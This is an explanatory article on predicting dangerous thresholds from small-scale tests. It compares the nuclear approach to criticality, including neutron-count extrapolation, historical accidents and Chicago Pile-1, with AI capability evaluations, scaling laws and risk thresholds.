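# Predicting dangerous thresholds from small-scale tests

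## Thresholds, small-scale tests and what extrapolation means

Some systems become dangerous only when a quantity, such as mass or skill at a task, passes a certain value, called the threshold. A bare ball of uranium-235 metal weighing 40 kilograms cannot keep a nuclear chain reaction going, but one of about 52 kilograms can. Developers of artificial intelligence worry that, beyond some level of skill, a model may be able to give people real help in causing serious harm, which weaker models could not.

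Engineers often find a limit by going past it, as when they load a beam until it breaks. With a critical mass or a dangerous AI model, going past the limit would itself be an accident. People therefore measure smaller or weaker systems, or run a limited number of trials, and use the results to predict the threshold of the full system, meaning the system at its real size and in its real use. Nuclear physicists have worked this way since the first reactor in 1942, but AI developers have much less practice at it.

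### Chain reactions and the factor k

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and new neutrons, an average of 2.42 when slow neutrons cause it, according to the US Department of Energy's training textbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, creating a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The reaction sustains itself as long as each fission causes, on average, at least one more, so it can continue even if most of the neutrons are lost.

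The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 (the assembly is subcritical), holds steady when k equals 1 (critical), and grows when k is above 1 (supercritical).

DOE follows one generation of 1,000 neutrons through a reactor at exactly k = 1. A few extra fissions by fast neutrons bring the number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out while still fast, nuclei capture 180 while the neutrons are slowing down, and another 100 leak out after slowing. Materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons, so the next generation is the same size as the last.

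A larger reactor has less surface for its volume, so it leaks a smaller fraction of its neutrons. With the same fuel and everything else unchanged, k would rise to about 1.16 if the reactor in this example grew until both leakage fractions fell by half, and would drop to about 0.85 if it shrank until both fractions rose by half.

Small departures of k from 1 matter because they compound. After n generations, N₀ neutrons have become N₀ × kⁿ. With k = 1.002, a thousand neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations, an increase of only 10.5%, but about 22 million after 5,000. With k = 0.998, practically none remain after 5,000 generations.

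### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to write, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model mostly practises predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. In post-training, developers refine the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for good outputs.

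Loss measures how badly the network predicts. At every position in a text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. If p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, the error at that position is −ln p, and the loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text. A network that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. No network can reach zero on ordinary prose, because people do not write predictably enough.

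Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of the model's scale. Training a large model takes 10²⁵ operations or more. Running the model after training also takes compute. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can solve harder problems when given more compute for these steps.

Loss measures how well a model predicts in general, not whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or correct a chemist's mistake. Developers test for such abilities with capability evaluations, which give a model particular tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, programming problems or office work in a simulated environment. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another with, for example, only the internet, and the difference between their results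 is the model's contribution.

The result of an evaluation depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out what the model can do. One developer's policy, reproduced in part in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the main methods as further training on the skill being tested, better prompts, having several copies of the model work together, and connecting the model to the most helpful tools. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to elicit it.

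### Thresholds in nature and thresholds that people draw

The threshold at k = 1 exists whether or not anyone knows about it. At that point, a population of neutrons sustains itself without an outside source, which instruments can detect. The mass of metal needed to reach the threshold depends on the metal's shape, density and surroundings, and a layer of material that reflects escaping neutrons back can reduce it several-fold, but the condition k = 1 stays the same.

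Most AI thresholds are of a different kind. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary", so someone has to choose it. AI companies write thresholds like this into their safety policies.

The threshold that has probably caused the most concern so far is the point at which a model gives real help to a novice attempting serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Whether help is meaningful depends on who the novice is (a biology student, or someone who has never worked in a laboratory), what the novice could have managed with a search engine and a textbook, and how large a gain counts. Raising the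 chance of success from one per cent to two per cent doubles it, and some people would draw the line there, while others would wait for a much larger absolute change. Each choice puts the threshold at a different place on the same series of models.

Nothing inside the network corresponds to any of these choices. The weights do not change abruptly when a model goes from giving slightly less help than the chosen amount to giving slightly more, and the loss need not show a kink. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. For example, if suppliers begin to check who is buying the materials for a biological weapon, the same model becomes less dangerous.

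A threshold based on training compute is easy to measure against, since anyone with the records can add up the operations, but choosing where to set it is still difficult. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. No experiment could settle which is right. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

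Capability thresholds need not be arbitrary, and Koessler and colleagues propose a way to derive them. Regulators or companies first set a limit on risk, such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the probability of a certain harm. They then trace the ways a model could lead to that harm and look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The procedure is sound in principle, but it depends on risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues concede are still highly unreliable. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues consulted agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what a good one would be.

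AI may have one threshold that is more like k = 1. If AI systems come to do the research that produces better AI systems, the process could reach a point where it sustains its own acceleration, and that point would not depend on anyone's definition of harm.

### Four directions in which a test can be small

"Small-scale" is ambiguous, because a test can fall short of the full system in several respects.

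The most obvious difference between a small-scale test and the full system is size. A physicist measures a half-built assembly before adding the rest of the fuel. An AI developer trains a series of small models before committing to a large one, and measures scale by training compute. For nuclear assemblies, the difference in size accounts for most of the difficulty of predicting the threshold.

Tests also cover far fewer uses than deployment does. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a one per cent chance of showing it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation a week with the same model, unchanged, the harmful behaviour would occur about 700 times a week.

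Tests also limit the effort spent on each task, because testers have limited time, computing power and techniques. The people they worry about may have more of all three. The company policy on elicitation described above therefore calls for extrapolating the testers' results to the resources of plausible attackers. How far to extrapolate depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state.

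The last direction is time. Testers can interact with today's models but can only infer what next year's will do. Extrapolating over time involves more than predicting the effects of size, because Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that better algorithms could produce a dangerous capability with no increase in training compute. A forecast over time therefore has to account for inventions that nobody has made yet, which a forecast over compute can leave out.

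A single test can be small in all four respects at once, and often is.

### Extrapolation distance and the direction of error

To extrapolate is to apply a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. The extrapolation distance is how far beyond that range the pattern is applied. If the largest model measured took 10²³ operations to train and the full system will take 10²⁵, the distance is a factor of 100 in compute. In the example of the rare behaviour, going from 10,000 test conversations to 700 million real ones is a factor of 70,000. The two factors are not comparable, and the larger one may be easier to extrapolate across because it only repeats the same process, whereas the system itself changes as compute increases.

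Predictions will be wrong, and the direction of the error matters a great deal. A safe-side error places the threshold too near, so people stop too early. Nuclear engineers call such an estimate conservative. An unsafe-side error places the threshold too far away, so people cross it without knowing. If an assembly will go critical at 50 layers of fuel, a prediction of 45 causes some delay and annoyance. A prediction of 55 lets the builders add the fiftieth layer while believing that the threshold is still five layers away.

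Errors on the safe side also do harm, because a company that stops while still far from a dangerous threshold loses a useful product. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds can be overly restrictive when companies ask only whether a capability could cause harm, and not how likely it is to do so. Still, the two kinds of error are seldom equally bad, and a method known to err on the safe side can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that errs in either direction.

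AI evaluations, if anything, err toward underestimating danger, because a model that fails a dangerous task may still complete it with different prompts or tools, or on another attempt. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Anyone who treats a failed test as proof that the model lacks the skill places the threshold too far off. Tests can also err in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues observe that results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work. Which error is larger will vary from test to test, so nobody can assume that an AI evaluation is conservative in the way an engineer would want.

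### What every prediction needs

Predicting a dangerous threshold from small-scale tests requires a quantity that people can measure below the threshold, a rule for how that quantity changes with scale, and the value the quantity takes at the threshold. Without that value, people can't use the rule to work out the scale at which the threshold will be reached.

For a nuclear assembly, the measured quantity is a detector's neutron count, and nobody disputes that the value marking the threshold is k = 1. The extrapolation rule is the weakest of the three. Physicists understand very well why k rises as an assembly grows, but how much each added piece raises it depends on the assembly's shape, its surroundings and how the piece fits in, so extending a line through the early measurements can misplace the point at which k reaches 1.

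For an AI model, the measured quantity is a loss or a test score, which is subject to the elicitation problems already described. The rule is often a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the score to training compute, model size or data. Both have real weaknesses, but the marking value is weaker still. Even if a developer could forecast exactly what the next model will score on a test of laboratory knowledge, the developer would still need to know which score corresponds to real help for a novice working in a laboratory, and that score has no known value equivalent to k = 1.

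## Predicting critical size from neutron counts

In an assembly with k below 1, every chain of fissions dies out, but a small neutron source can maintain a steady population of neutrons by starting new chains. This population is larger when k is closer to 1 because the chains last longer. A nearby detector therefore counts more neutrons each time the operators add fuel or pull out a neutron-absorbing control rod. From the rise in the count, they can estimate how much more fuel or rod withdrawal would make the assembly critical.

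### How a subcritical assembly multiplies neutrons

Suppose the source releases S neutrons during each generation. Each batch of S neutrons leaves kS in the next generation and k²S in the one after that, while the source keeps adding fresh batches. Once the source has run for long enough, the assembly holds S neutrons from the newest batch, kS from the batch before, k²S from the one before that, and so on back. The total is S × M, where

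M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying M by k gives k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same sum without its first term. So M − kM = 1, and

M = 1/(1 − k).

The subcritical multiplication, 1/(1 − k), is 10 when k is 0.9, 20 when k is 0.95 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 it has no finite value, because every batch of neutrons persists and the source keeps adding more.

Halving the distance to k = 1 doubles M, and so doubles the count. In an example from DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a detector counts 42 neutrons per second when k is 0.9901 and 83 when k is 0.9950.

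### Why physicists plot the inverse

The threshold is hard to predict from a graph of M because the curve keeps getting steeper and, as DOE notes, there is no value of M at which the reactor clearly becomes critical. The inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the threshold. An operator can estimate the threshold by drawing a straight line through the 1/M points and extending it to the axis.

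Calculating M requires the strength of the source, which operators usually do not know, so they take a reference count before they start and divide it by each later count. If k₀ is the value of k at the start, this ratio equals (1 − k)/(1 − k₀). It starts at 1 whatever the value of k₀, and it reaches zero at the same point as the true 1/M. The strength of the source and the sensitivity of the detector cancel out as long as neither changes. The builders of the first reactor watched a falling curve of this kind in 1942.

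### A worked example

In a DOE training module, trainees use counts from a reactor start-up to estimate where the reactor will go critical. The operators pull the control rods out two inches at a time. The last column below, which is not from the module, shows where a straight line through each reading and the previous one would reach zero.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Count per second | Reference count ÷ count | Predicted critical position (inches) |
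|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The predictions can be calculated without a graph. If the count goes from C₁ to C₂ over a step of length d, the line reaches zero at a distance of d × C₁/(C₂ − C₁) past the second measurement. For the first pair of counts, this is 2 × 50/5, or 20 inches past the two-inch mark.

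DOE plots all the points and estimates a critical size of approximately 13 inches. Every pair of points after the first gives a prediction close to this, but the first pair's prediction is almost nine inches too high. Operators who stopped two inches short of that prediction, at 20 inches, would already be about seven inches past the threshold.

The first prediction depends on a difference of only five counts per second. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count typically varies by about its square root. Counting for ten seconds at 55 per second gives 550 neutrons, with a variation of about 23, or a little over 2 per second. A reading of 53 per second instead of 55 would have moved the predicted critical position to 35 inches, and a reading of 57 would have moved it to 16 inches. An error of the same relative size at 12 inches would hardly change the prediction, because the count there has more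 than doubled since the previous reading.

The slow start may also have a physical cause. A control rod usually has less effect near the ends of its travel, where there are fewer neutrons for it to absorb, so the first inches of withdrawal change k less than those in the middle. More careful counting would not correct for this, and operators would discover it only by taking the next reading.

The extrapolation distance shrinks throughout the approach, from 20 inches beyond the last reading for the first prediction to 1.2 inches for the final one. Operators should therefore discard early predictions as better ones arrive, rather than average them in. An average of all six would give 14.7 inches, well past the threshold.

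### Why the line bends

The plot is straight only if the count is proportional to 1/(1 − k) and each step raises k by the same amount. Neither condition holds exactly in a real approach to criticality.

Fuel near the middle of a reactor usually raises k more than fuel at the edge, because neutrons born in the middle are less likely to escape. The order of loading therefore changes the shape of the curve. The Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME, 2020) warns in the instructions for an experiment on its training reactor that if the most effective fuel elements go in last, the curve falls slowly at first and then steeply. The early points then predict a much larger amount of fuel than the reactor needs. Loading the most effective elements first makes the curve fall steeply and then flatten, so every prediction along the way is safe because it is too low.

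The positions of the source and the detector matter too. A detector close to the source picks up many neutrons that come straight from it without causing any fission, and adding fuel does not change their number. Suppose that 90 counts per second come directly from the source and the assembly contributes 10 × M. The total is 110 at k = 0.5 and 140 at k = 0.8. A line through these two readings would put the threshold at k = 1.9, far above the true value of 1. Readings at 0.90 and 0.95 would put it at 1.045, and readings at 0.98 and 0.99 at 1.002, because neutrons from fission increasingly outnumber the direct ones. BME places the source on one side of the core and the detector on the other, so that neutrons have to pass through the fuel to be counted.

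Bending also occurs because neutrons from a source at one spot start out bunched around it, and their fissions take several generations to spread into a pattern that depends only on the assembly. This pattern is called the fundamental mode, and k describes multiplication in it. Compared with a neutron in the fundamental mode, a source neutron may start more fissions if released at the centre and fewer if released near the surface.

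*Fundamental-mode sources in approach to critical experiments* (2000), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, expresses the effect as a factor g*. This is the ratio of the multiplication that the actual source produces to the multiplication that a source spread out in the fundamental mode would produce. The plotted quantity then becomes

1/M = (1 − k)/g*.

If g* stays constant, the plot of 1/M against k is a straight line that reaches zero at k = 1, even if g* is far from 1. If g* changes during the approach, extrapolation gives the wrong critical point. For example, if g* rises from 0.8 to 1.0 as k goes from 0.8 to 0.9, 1/M falls from 0.25 to 0.10. A line through those points reaches zero at k = 0.97, which is a safe error because it predicts criticality too early. If g* instead falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 1/M falls from 0.20 to 0.125 and the line reaches zero at k = 1.07,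 which is unsafe because the assembly would go critical before the predicted point.

Once there are enough points to see the curve's shape, it shows which error is occurring. According to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a curve is conservative if it is concave up, sagging below a straight line drawn between its ends, but not if it bulges above that line. The first three points of the DOE example bulge, which is why the first prediction was so far off.

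The Los Alamos paper proposes predicting g* to determine in advance which way a curve will bend. The calculation is difficult. In a test on a Japanese research assembly, measured and calculated values differed by 30%, which the paper attributes partly to nuclear data that may not have suited that assembly. An error of that size would do no harm if it stayed constant throughout an approach, but there is no guarantee that it will.

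### Waiting for the count to settle

After each step, the count climbs towards a new steady level. The climb takes longer as k approaches 1 because M is a sum over past batches of neutrons, and when k is close to 1 even very old batches still contribute. If a source starts up in an assembly with no neutrons in it, the population reaches 99% of its final level after about 44 generations at k = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

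A generation usually lasts a small fraction of a second, so these numbers alone would account for only a short wait. Most of the delay comes from a small share of the neutrons, less than 1% in uranium fuel, that emerge seconds or even a minute after fission, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. DOE tells operators to expect a settling time of one to two minutes, and longer near critical.

Reading the count before it settles gives a number that is too low, which makes the threshold look farther away. In the DOE example, an operator at 10 inches might record 160 counts per second while the count is still rising to 192. Combined with the reading from 8 inches, this would predict a critical position of 16 inches instead of 13.3. The error grows as the approach continues, because the count takes longer to settle near the threshold, where operators have the least room for a mistake.

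In November 1951, an experiment at the Hanford Works in Washington State went supercritical after operators remotely withdrew a safety rod in steps, with too little time between them. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) reports that nobody was hurt, but that radioactive solution contaminated the experimental area.

A count that levels off normally means the assembly is still subcritical. At k = 1, with the source in place, each generation has S more neutrons than the last, so the count climbs in a straight line. Above 1, it climbs faster and faster. Students at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia check more directly after several of their steps by pulling the source out of the reactor and watching the signal. The signal dies away if the reactor is subcritical, holds steady if it is critical, and keeps growing if it is supercritical.

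Both checks depend on a working detector. At Vinca in Yugoslavia in 1958, researchers were raising the level of heavy water to bring an experimental reactor close to critical. After the last step, two of their three detectors levelled off as before. The third behaved erratically, and they disconnected it. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the other two had levelled off because they had reached their maximum reading, while the power kept rising. Several minutes later one of the researchers smelled ozone and realised what was happening. Of the six people present, one died and the other five had severe radiation sickness.

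### How large a step to take

McLaughlin and colleagues examined 38 accidents in reactors and experiments, 33 of which happened in facilities where people were studying the assemblies themselves. In the foreword to its standard for such experiments, the American Nuclear Society acknowledges that they carry a higher chance of an accidental burst of fissions than would be tolerated in a power-producing reactor. It considers the risk acceptable because the assemblies contain little accumulated radioactive material or stored energy, so a properly designed facility can protect people as long as they follow simple operating rules.

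The basic rule is to add a little, wait, plot the new point, and extrapolate to zero before deciding on the next addition. A stricter principle, "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical," appears in the account of a fatal 1968 accident in the Soviet Union, where a specialist had ignored it. Under this principle, a good result from a similar arrangement is no substitute for measuring the present one.

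Operators could also limit each step to a fraction of the predicted distance to critical. In the DOE example, the first pair of readings gave a prediction of 20 more inches. A limit of one half would have let the operators withdraw the rods another 10 inches, to 12 inches, which is a little over an inch short of critical, even though the prediction was very bad. But if chance had made the second count 53 instead of 55, the same limit would have let them go to almost 19 inches, far past critical. Because a fractional limit depends on the accuracy of the prediction, the first few steps need a small fixed limit as well.

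Near the end of an approach, the pieces themselves can be too large. Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues (2014), in *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass*, describe a safety training exercise at the US National Criticality Experiments Research Center in which trainees add identical units one at a time. Eventually even the smallest available addition will take the assembly slightly above critical, and the instructors have to know by how much before they allow it. They use the last two points of the plot to estimate n_c, the number of units at which the assembly would be exactly critical. For n units they then predict

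k = (n/n_c)^0.30.

Going slightly above critical (k = 1) is tolerable because the chain reaction still needs the late neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Once k exceeds 1 by about the fraction of neutrons that arrive late, 0.008 in this exercise, the reaction can grow on the immediate neutrons alone, far too quickly for anyone to control. Engineers call that excess one dollar.

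In five runs of the exercise in 2012 and 2013, the predicted values of k for the final addition were 1.005, 1.004, 1.003, 1.001 and 1.000. The measured values were 1.002, 1.002, 1.003, 1.002 and 1.000. Two predictions were too high, which is the safe direction, two matched the measurement to three decimal places, and one was too low by 0.001. No run exceeded 0.40 dollars of reactivity. Hutchinson and colleagues found that an exponent of 0.25 would fit the results better, but they describe the current method as conservative because its exponent of 0.30 gives a higher k above critical.

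In the same exercise, a computer simulation made beforehand put the critical number of units about 7% below the average that the real runs required. Hutchinson and colleagues expect the main cause was missing data on how neutrons scatter in the plastic between the units. The error happened to be on the safe side, but the instructors did not have to depend on that, because they estimated n_c from measurements of the assembly itself.

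Experimenters also need a way to stop the reaction if the prediction is wrong. In the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026), the committee responsible for the standard confirmed that each automatic safety device must be able to make the assembly subcritical by at least one dollar of reactivity on its own.

Step limits cannot protect against a part that moves unintentionally. At Livermore in California in 1963, experimenters brought an assembly together in stages and completed seven measurements without trouble. The eighth stage also looked normal until the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, one component had probably caught on others and lifted them, and these then dropped into place. The earlier measurements no longer matched the arrangement of the parts. The experimenters were shielded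 from the assembly, and none received a serious dose.

### A misjudged approach at the Kurchatov Institute

In February 1971, researchers at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow were comparing iron and beryllium as reflectors, which send escaping neutrons back into a reactor core. The core became critical when enough water covered the fuel rods, so the researchers controlled it by pumping water into the tank.

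With the safety rods inserted and the core completely flooded, the experimenters' first arrangement of fuel was deeply subcritical, by about 10%, and replacing its iron reflector with beryllium raised the reactivity by only 0.8%. They then built a second core with a different distribution of fuel and neutron absorbers, and left the beryllium in place. The calculations for this core covered only an iron reflector. Because beryllium had made little difference in the first core, the supervisor assumed it would make little difference in the second and ordered no new calculations.

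The next morning he switched on the pump without waiting for the console operator or the supervising physicist. The core had no neutron source, so there was no steady signal for judging the approach to criticality, and nobody was plotting the counts. He stood near the tank, discussing the experiment with a visiting scientist, until they saw blue light reflected from the ceiling and heard the neutron indicator speeding up. They ran, but the pump kept going for another five to seven minutes, until somebody cut the electricity at a substation. During that time the core went through about 50 bursts. Each burst boiled and splashed water out of the tank, which stopped the reaction until the pump refilled it. Both men received about 1,500 rem to their feet, enough to cause severe injury.

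Later measurements and calculations showed that the difference between iron and beryllium was about 10% in the second core, some twelve times the supervisor's figure of 0.8%, which was a sound measurement of the first core. The difference was probably larger because the outermost fuel rods of the second core contained no absorber and lay beyond the reach of the safety rods, so the reflector sent neutrons back into fuel where nothing held the reaction down. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the facility's rules required a full crew, a source in the core, safety rods in place, water added in steps, and an extrapolation of 1/M to the critical value after every step.

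## How the predictions for Chicago Pile-1 compared with the outcome

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set into them. A team led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built it in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and it sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The team predicted its critical size in two ways, from small test piles that could never go critical and from neutron counts during construction. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report that the US government kept secret until 1951, gives enough figures to compare both predictions with the outcome.

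### Test piles that could never go critical

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Graphite helps by slowing the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. In 1941 nobody knew whether a pile of natural uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction at any size.

Whether a pile can go critical, and at what size, depends on k∞, the multiplication factor of a pile so large that no neutrons escape. If k∞ is below 1, no amount of material will sustain a reaction. If it is above 1, a large enough pile will go critical, and the higher k∞ is, the smaller that pile can be.

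Fermi devised the "exponential experiment" to measure k∞ without building anything close to critical size. His first pile of this kind, at Columbia University in 1941, gave a disappointing 0.87. According to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008), k∞ first rose above 1 in August 1942, when a delivery of very pure uranium oxide brought it to 1.04. Thirty subcritical piles preceded the reactor, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). In *Piles of piles*, Reed (2020) counts about 90 piles of all kinds in six countries by the end of 1946, including some graphite columns with no uranium.

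Piles 18, 27 and 29 tested the materials for the reactor itself. Each was 99 inches square and about 124 inches high, with 15 layers of uranium-bearing graphite alternating with 15 layers of plain graphite. Radium-beryllium sources below the lattice sent neutrons upwards. Cadmium sheets, which absorb slow neutrons strongly, covered the top and sides to stop escaping neutrons bouncing back in from the room. The experimenters placed indium foils at several heights. Indium becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so each foil's radioactivity measured the neutron intensity at its position.

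Intensity falls with height because some neutrons leak out through the sides and nuclei absorb others. Far enough above the source, it falls by the same fraction with each equal step in height, in proportion to e^(−x/b), where x is the height and b is the distance over which the intensity drops to 37% of its value. In pile 18, the corrected count fell from 34,161 per minute to 4,587 over 125.8 cm. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these counts is 2.01, so b is a little under 63 cm. A fit to readings at three heights gave 62.74 cm.

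If k∞ were exactly 1, new neutrons from fission would just replace the absorbed ones. Only leakage through the sides would then reduce the intensity, and in a column of this width b would be 57.8 cm. The measured intensity fell more slowly, so fission was producing more neutrons than the material absorbed. The formula for this surplus is

ν² = 2π²/a² − 1/b²,

where a is the width of the column. The experimenters used an effective width of 256.9 cm, about 5 cm more than the physical width, because the curve of neutron intensity reaches zero slightly outside the surface. For pile 18, the two terms are 299 and 254 millionths per square centimetre, which leaves 45 millionths for ν².

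The value of ν² belongs to the material and stays the same whatever the size or shape of the pile. To get from there to k∞, the experimenters used

k∞ = 1 + L²ν²,

where L, the migration length, measures how far neutrons wander between their birth and their absorption. In pile 18, L² was 712 cm², so k∞ was 1.032.

Pile 27 was identical except that its graphite was purer. The experimenters had too little uranium metal to fill a whole lattice for pile 29, so they replaced four layers of oxide in the middle of a pile with metal. The ratio of the intensity below these layers to the intensity above them fell from 7.0 to 6.2, and they used this change to calculate b for the metal alone.

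| Test pile | Material | b (cm) | ν² (millionths per cm²) | k∞ | Critical radius (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Oxide, poorer graphite | 62.74 | 45 | 1.032 | 468 |
| 27 | Oxide, purer graphite | 64.52 | 58.9 | 1.039 | 409 |
| 29 | Metal, purest graphite | 71.10 | 101.7 | 1.07 | 312 |

The last column, which is not in Fermi's report, gives the size at which a bare sphere of each material would go critical. In such a sphere, the neutron intensity at a distance r from the centre is proportional to sin(νr)/r. It has to reach zero at the surface, which first happens when νr equals π, so the critical radius is

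R = π/ν.

L does not appear in this formula. An error in the migration length would have given the wrong k∞ but the right critical size.

### The predicted radius and the real one

The builders had only about six tons of uranium metal, so they built Pile-1 from different lattices and put the best materials near the centre. To predict its size, Fermi averaged the values of ν² that the test piles had given for these lattices. He weighted each lattice by its volume multiplied by the mean square of the neutron density there, since a good material has more effect where there are more neutrons. Metal made up about a tenth of the uranium lumps but received 39% of the weight. The average came to 73.4 millionths, which corresponds to a critical radius of 367 cm.

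The finished pile was a flattened ball, 309 cm from centre to top and 388 cm from centre to side. Fermi converted this to the radius of an equivalent sphere with

3/R² = 1/309² + 1/388² + 1/388²,

which gives 355 cm and a ν² of 78.3 millionths. The test piles had therefore overestimated the critical radius by 3% and the critical volume by 10%. The finished pile was also about one layer past critical, so the true critical radius was nearer 353 cm and the error nearer 4%. This was an unsafe-side error, equivalent to three or four layers of bricks near the top of the pile.

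Fermi concluded that the test piles had underestimated k∞ by 0.003 or 0.004, about a third of a per cent. That is a very good measurement of k∞, but the critical size depends on k∞ − 1, which was only about 0.05, so the error in k∞ − 1 was about 7%.

The experiment had the same weakness, because ν² is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 1% in b, or of 2 cm in the effective width, would be enough to explain the whole discrepancy. The experimenters had already corrected their counts by up to 3% for the nearness of the source and the top of the pile. The averaging could also have contributed, since Fermi called his calculation of the weights an attempt. *The First Self-Sustaining Chain Reaction Pile*, an appendix to the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the bomb project, acknowledges that the prediction also depended on the averaging, but concludes that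 the measured multiplication factors were too low.

The 3% figure measures the accuracy of the method, because Fermi calculated the average for the pile as built. The original plan was much less accurate. It called for a sphere 26 feet across with about 75 layers, but the pile went critical at about 56. The Smyth Report describes this as three quarters of the height required by "the most cautious estimates", and the U.S. Department of Energy calls the original estimates pessimistic. The team had also hung a balloon-cloth tent around the pile so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons, if the reaction did not start.

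These estimates were cautious about whether the pile would work, but they erred on the unsafe side for the risk of an accidental chain reaction. If the builders had completed the sphere with material of the same average quality and no absorbers, k would have been roughly 1.01. That is close to or past one dollar above critical, where the reaction grows too fast to control. The builders avoided this by measuring the pile as it grew.

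### Measuring the pile as it grew

Every night during construction, the builders left an indium foil as close as possible to the centre of the structure, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. Between these measurements, they took readings from a neutron counter in a slot about 43 inches above the floor. They added no neutron source, because some uranium nuclei split spontaneously and release enough neutrons to measure.

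The inverse-count method was harder to apply to Pile-1 because it assumes a constant source, and each new layer added uranium that emitted more source neutrons. Neutrons also take longer to escape from a larger pile. The activity at the centre would therefore have risen even if k∞ had been exactly 1.

Fermi could calculate how much of the rise in activity to expect from size alone. When k∞ is 1, a neutron and its successors wander at random until they leave the pile, and the number of steps this takes is proportional to the square of the pile's radius, R. The activity at the centre, A, then grows as R², so R²/A stays constant. When k∞ is above 1, A grows faster than R², and R²/A falls to zero at the critical size. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A, rather than 1/A, against the number of layers.

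Fermi also needed a value of R for a half-built pile, which looked like a ball with the top sliced off. Calculating it exactly would have been a major mathematical task, so for each stage he drew an equivalent flattened ellipsoid, a procedure he considered "rather easy and not too arbitrary", and calculated its effective radius with the formula above.

The first four columns of the table below give his results. The last two, which are not his, show where a straight line through each reading and the previous one would reach zero, first for R²/A and then for 1/A.

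| Layers | Activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A | Critical layer predicted from R²/A | Critical layer predicted from 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | – | – |
| 19 | 78 | 158 | 320 | 37 | 24 |
| 23 | 119 | 187 | 294 | 68 | 31 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 48 | 33 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 | 51 | 37 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 | 47 | 40 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 51 | 44 |
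| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 | 51 | 47 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 55 | 52 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 | 53 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| 57 | grows without limit | 356 | – | – | – |

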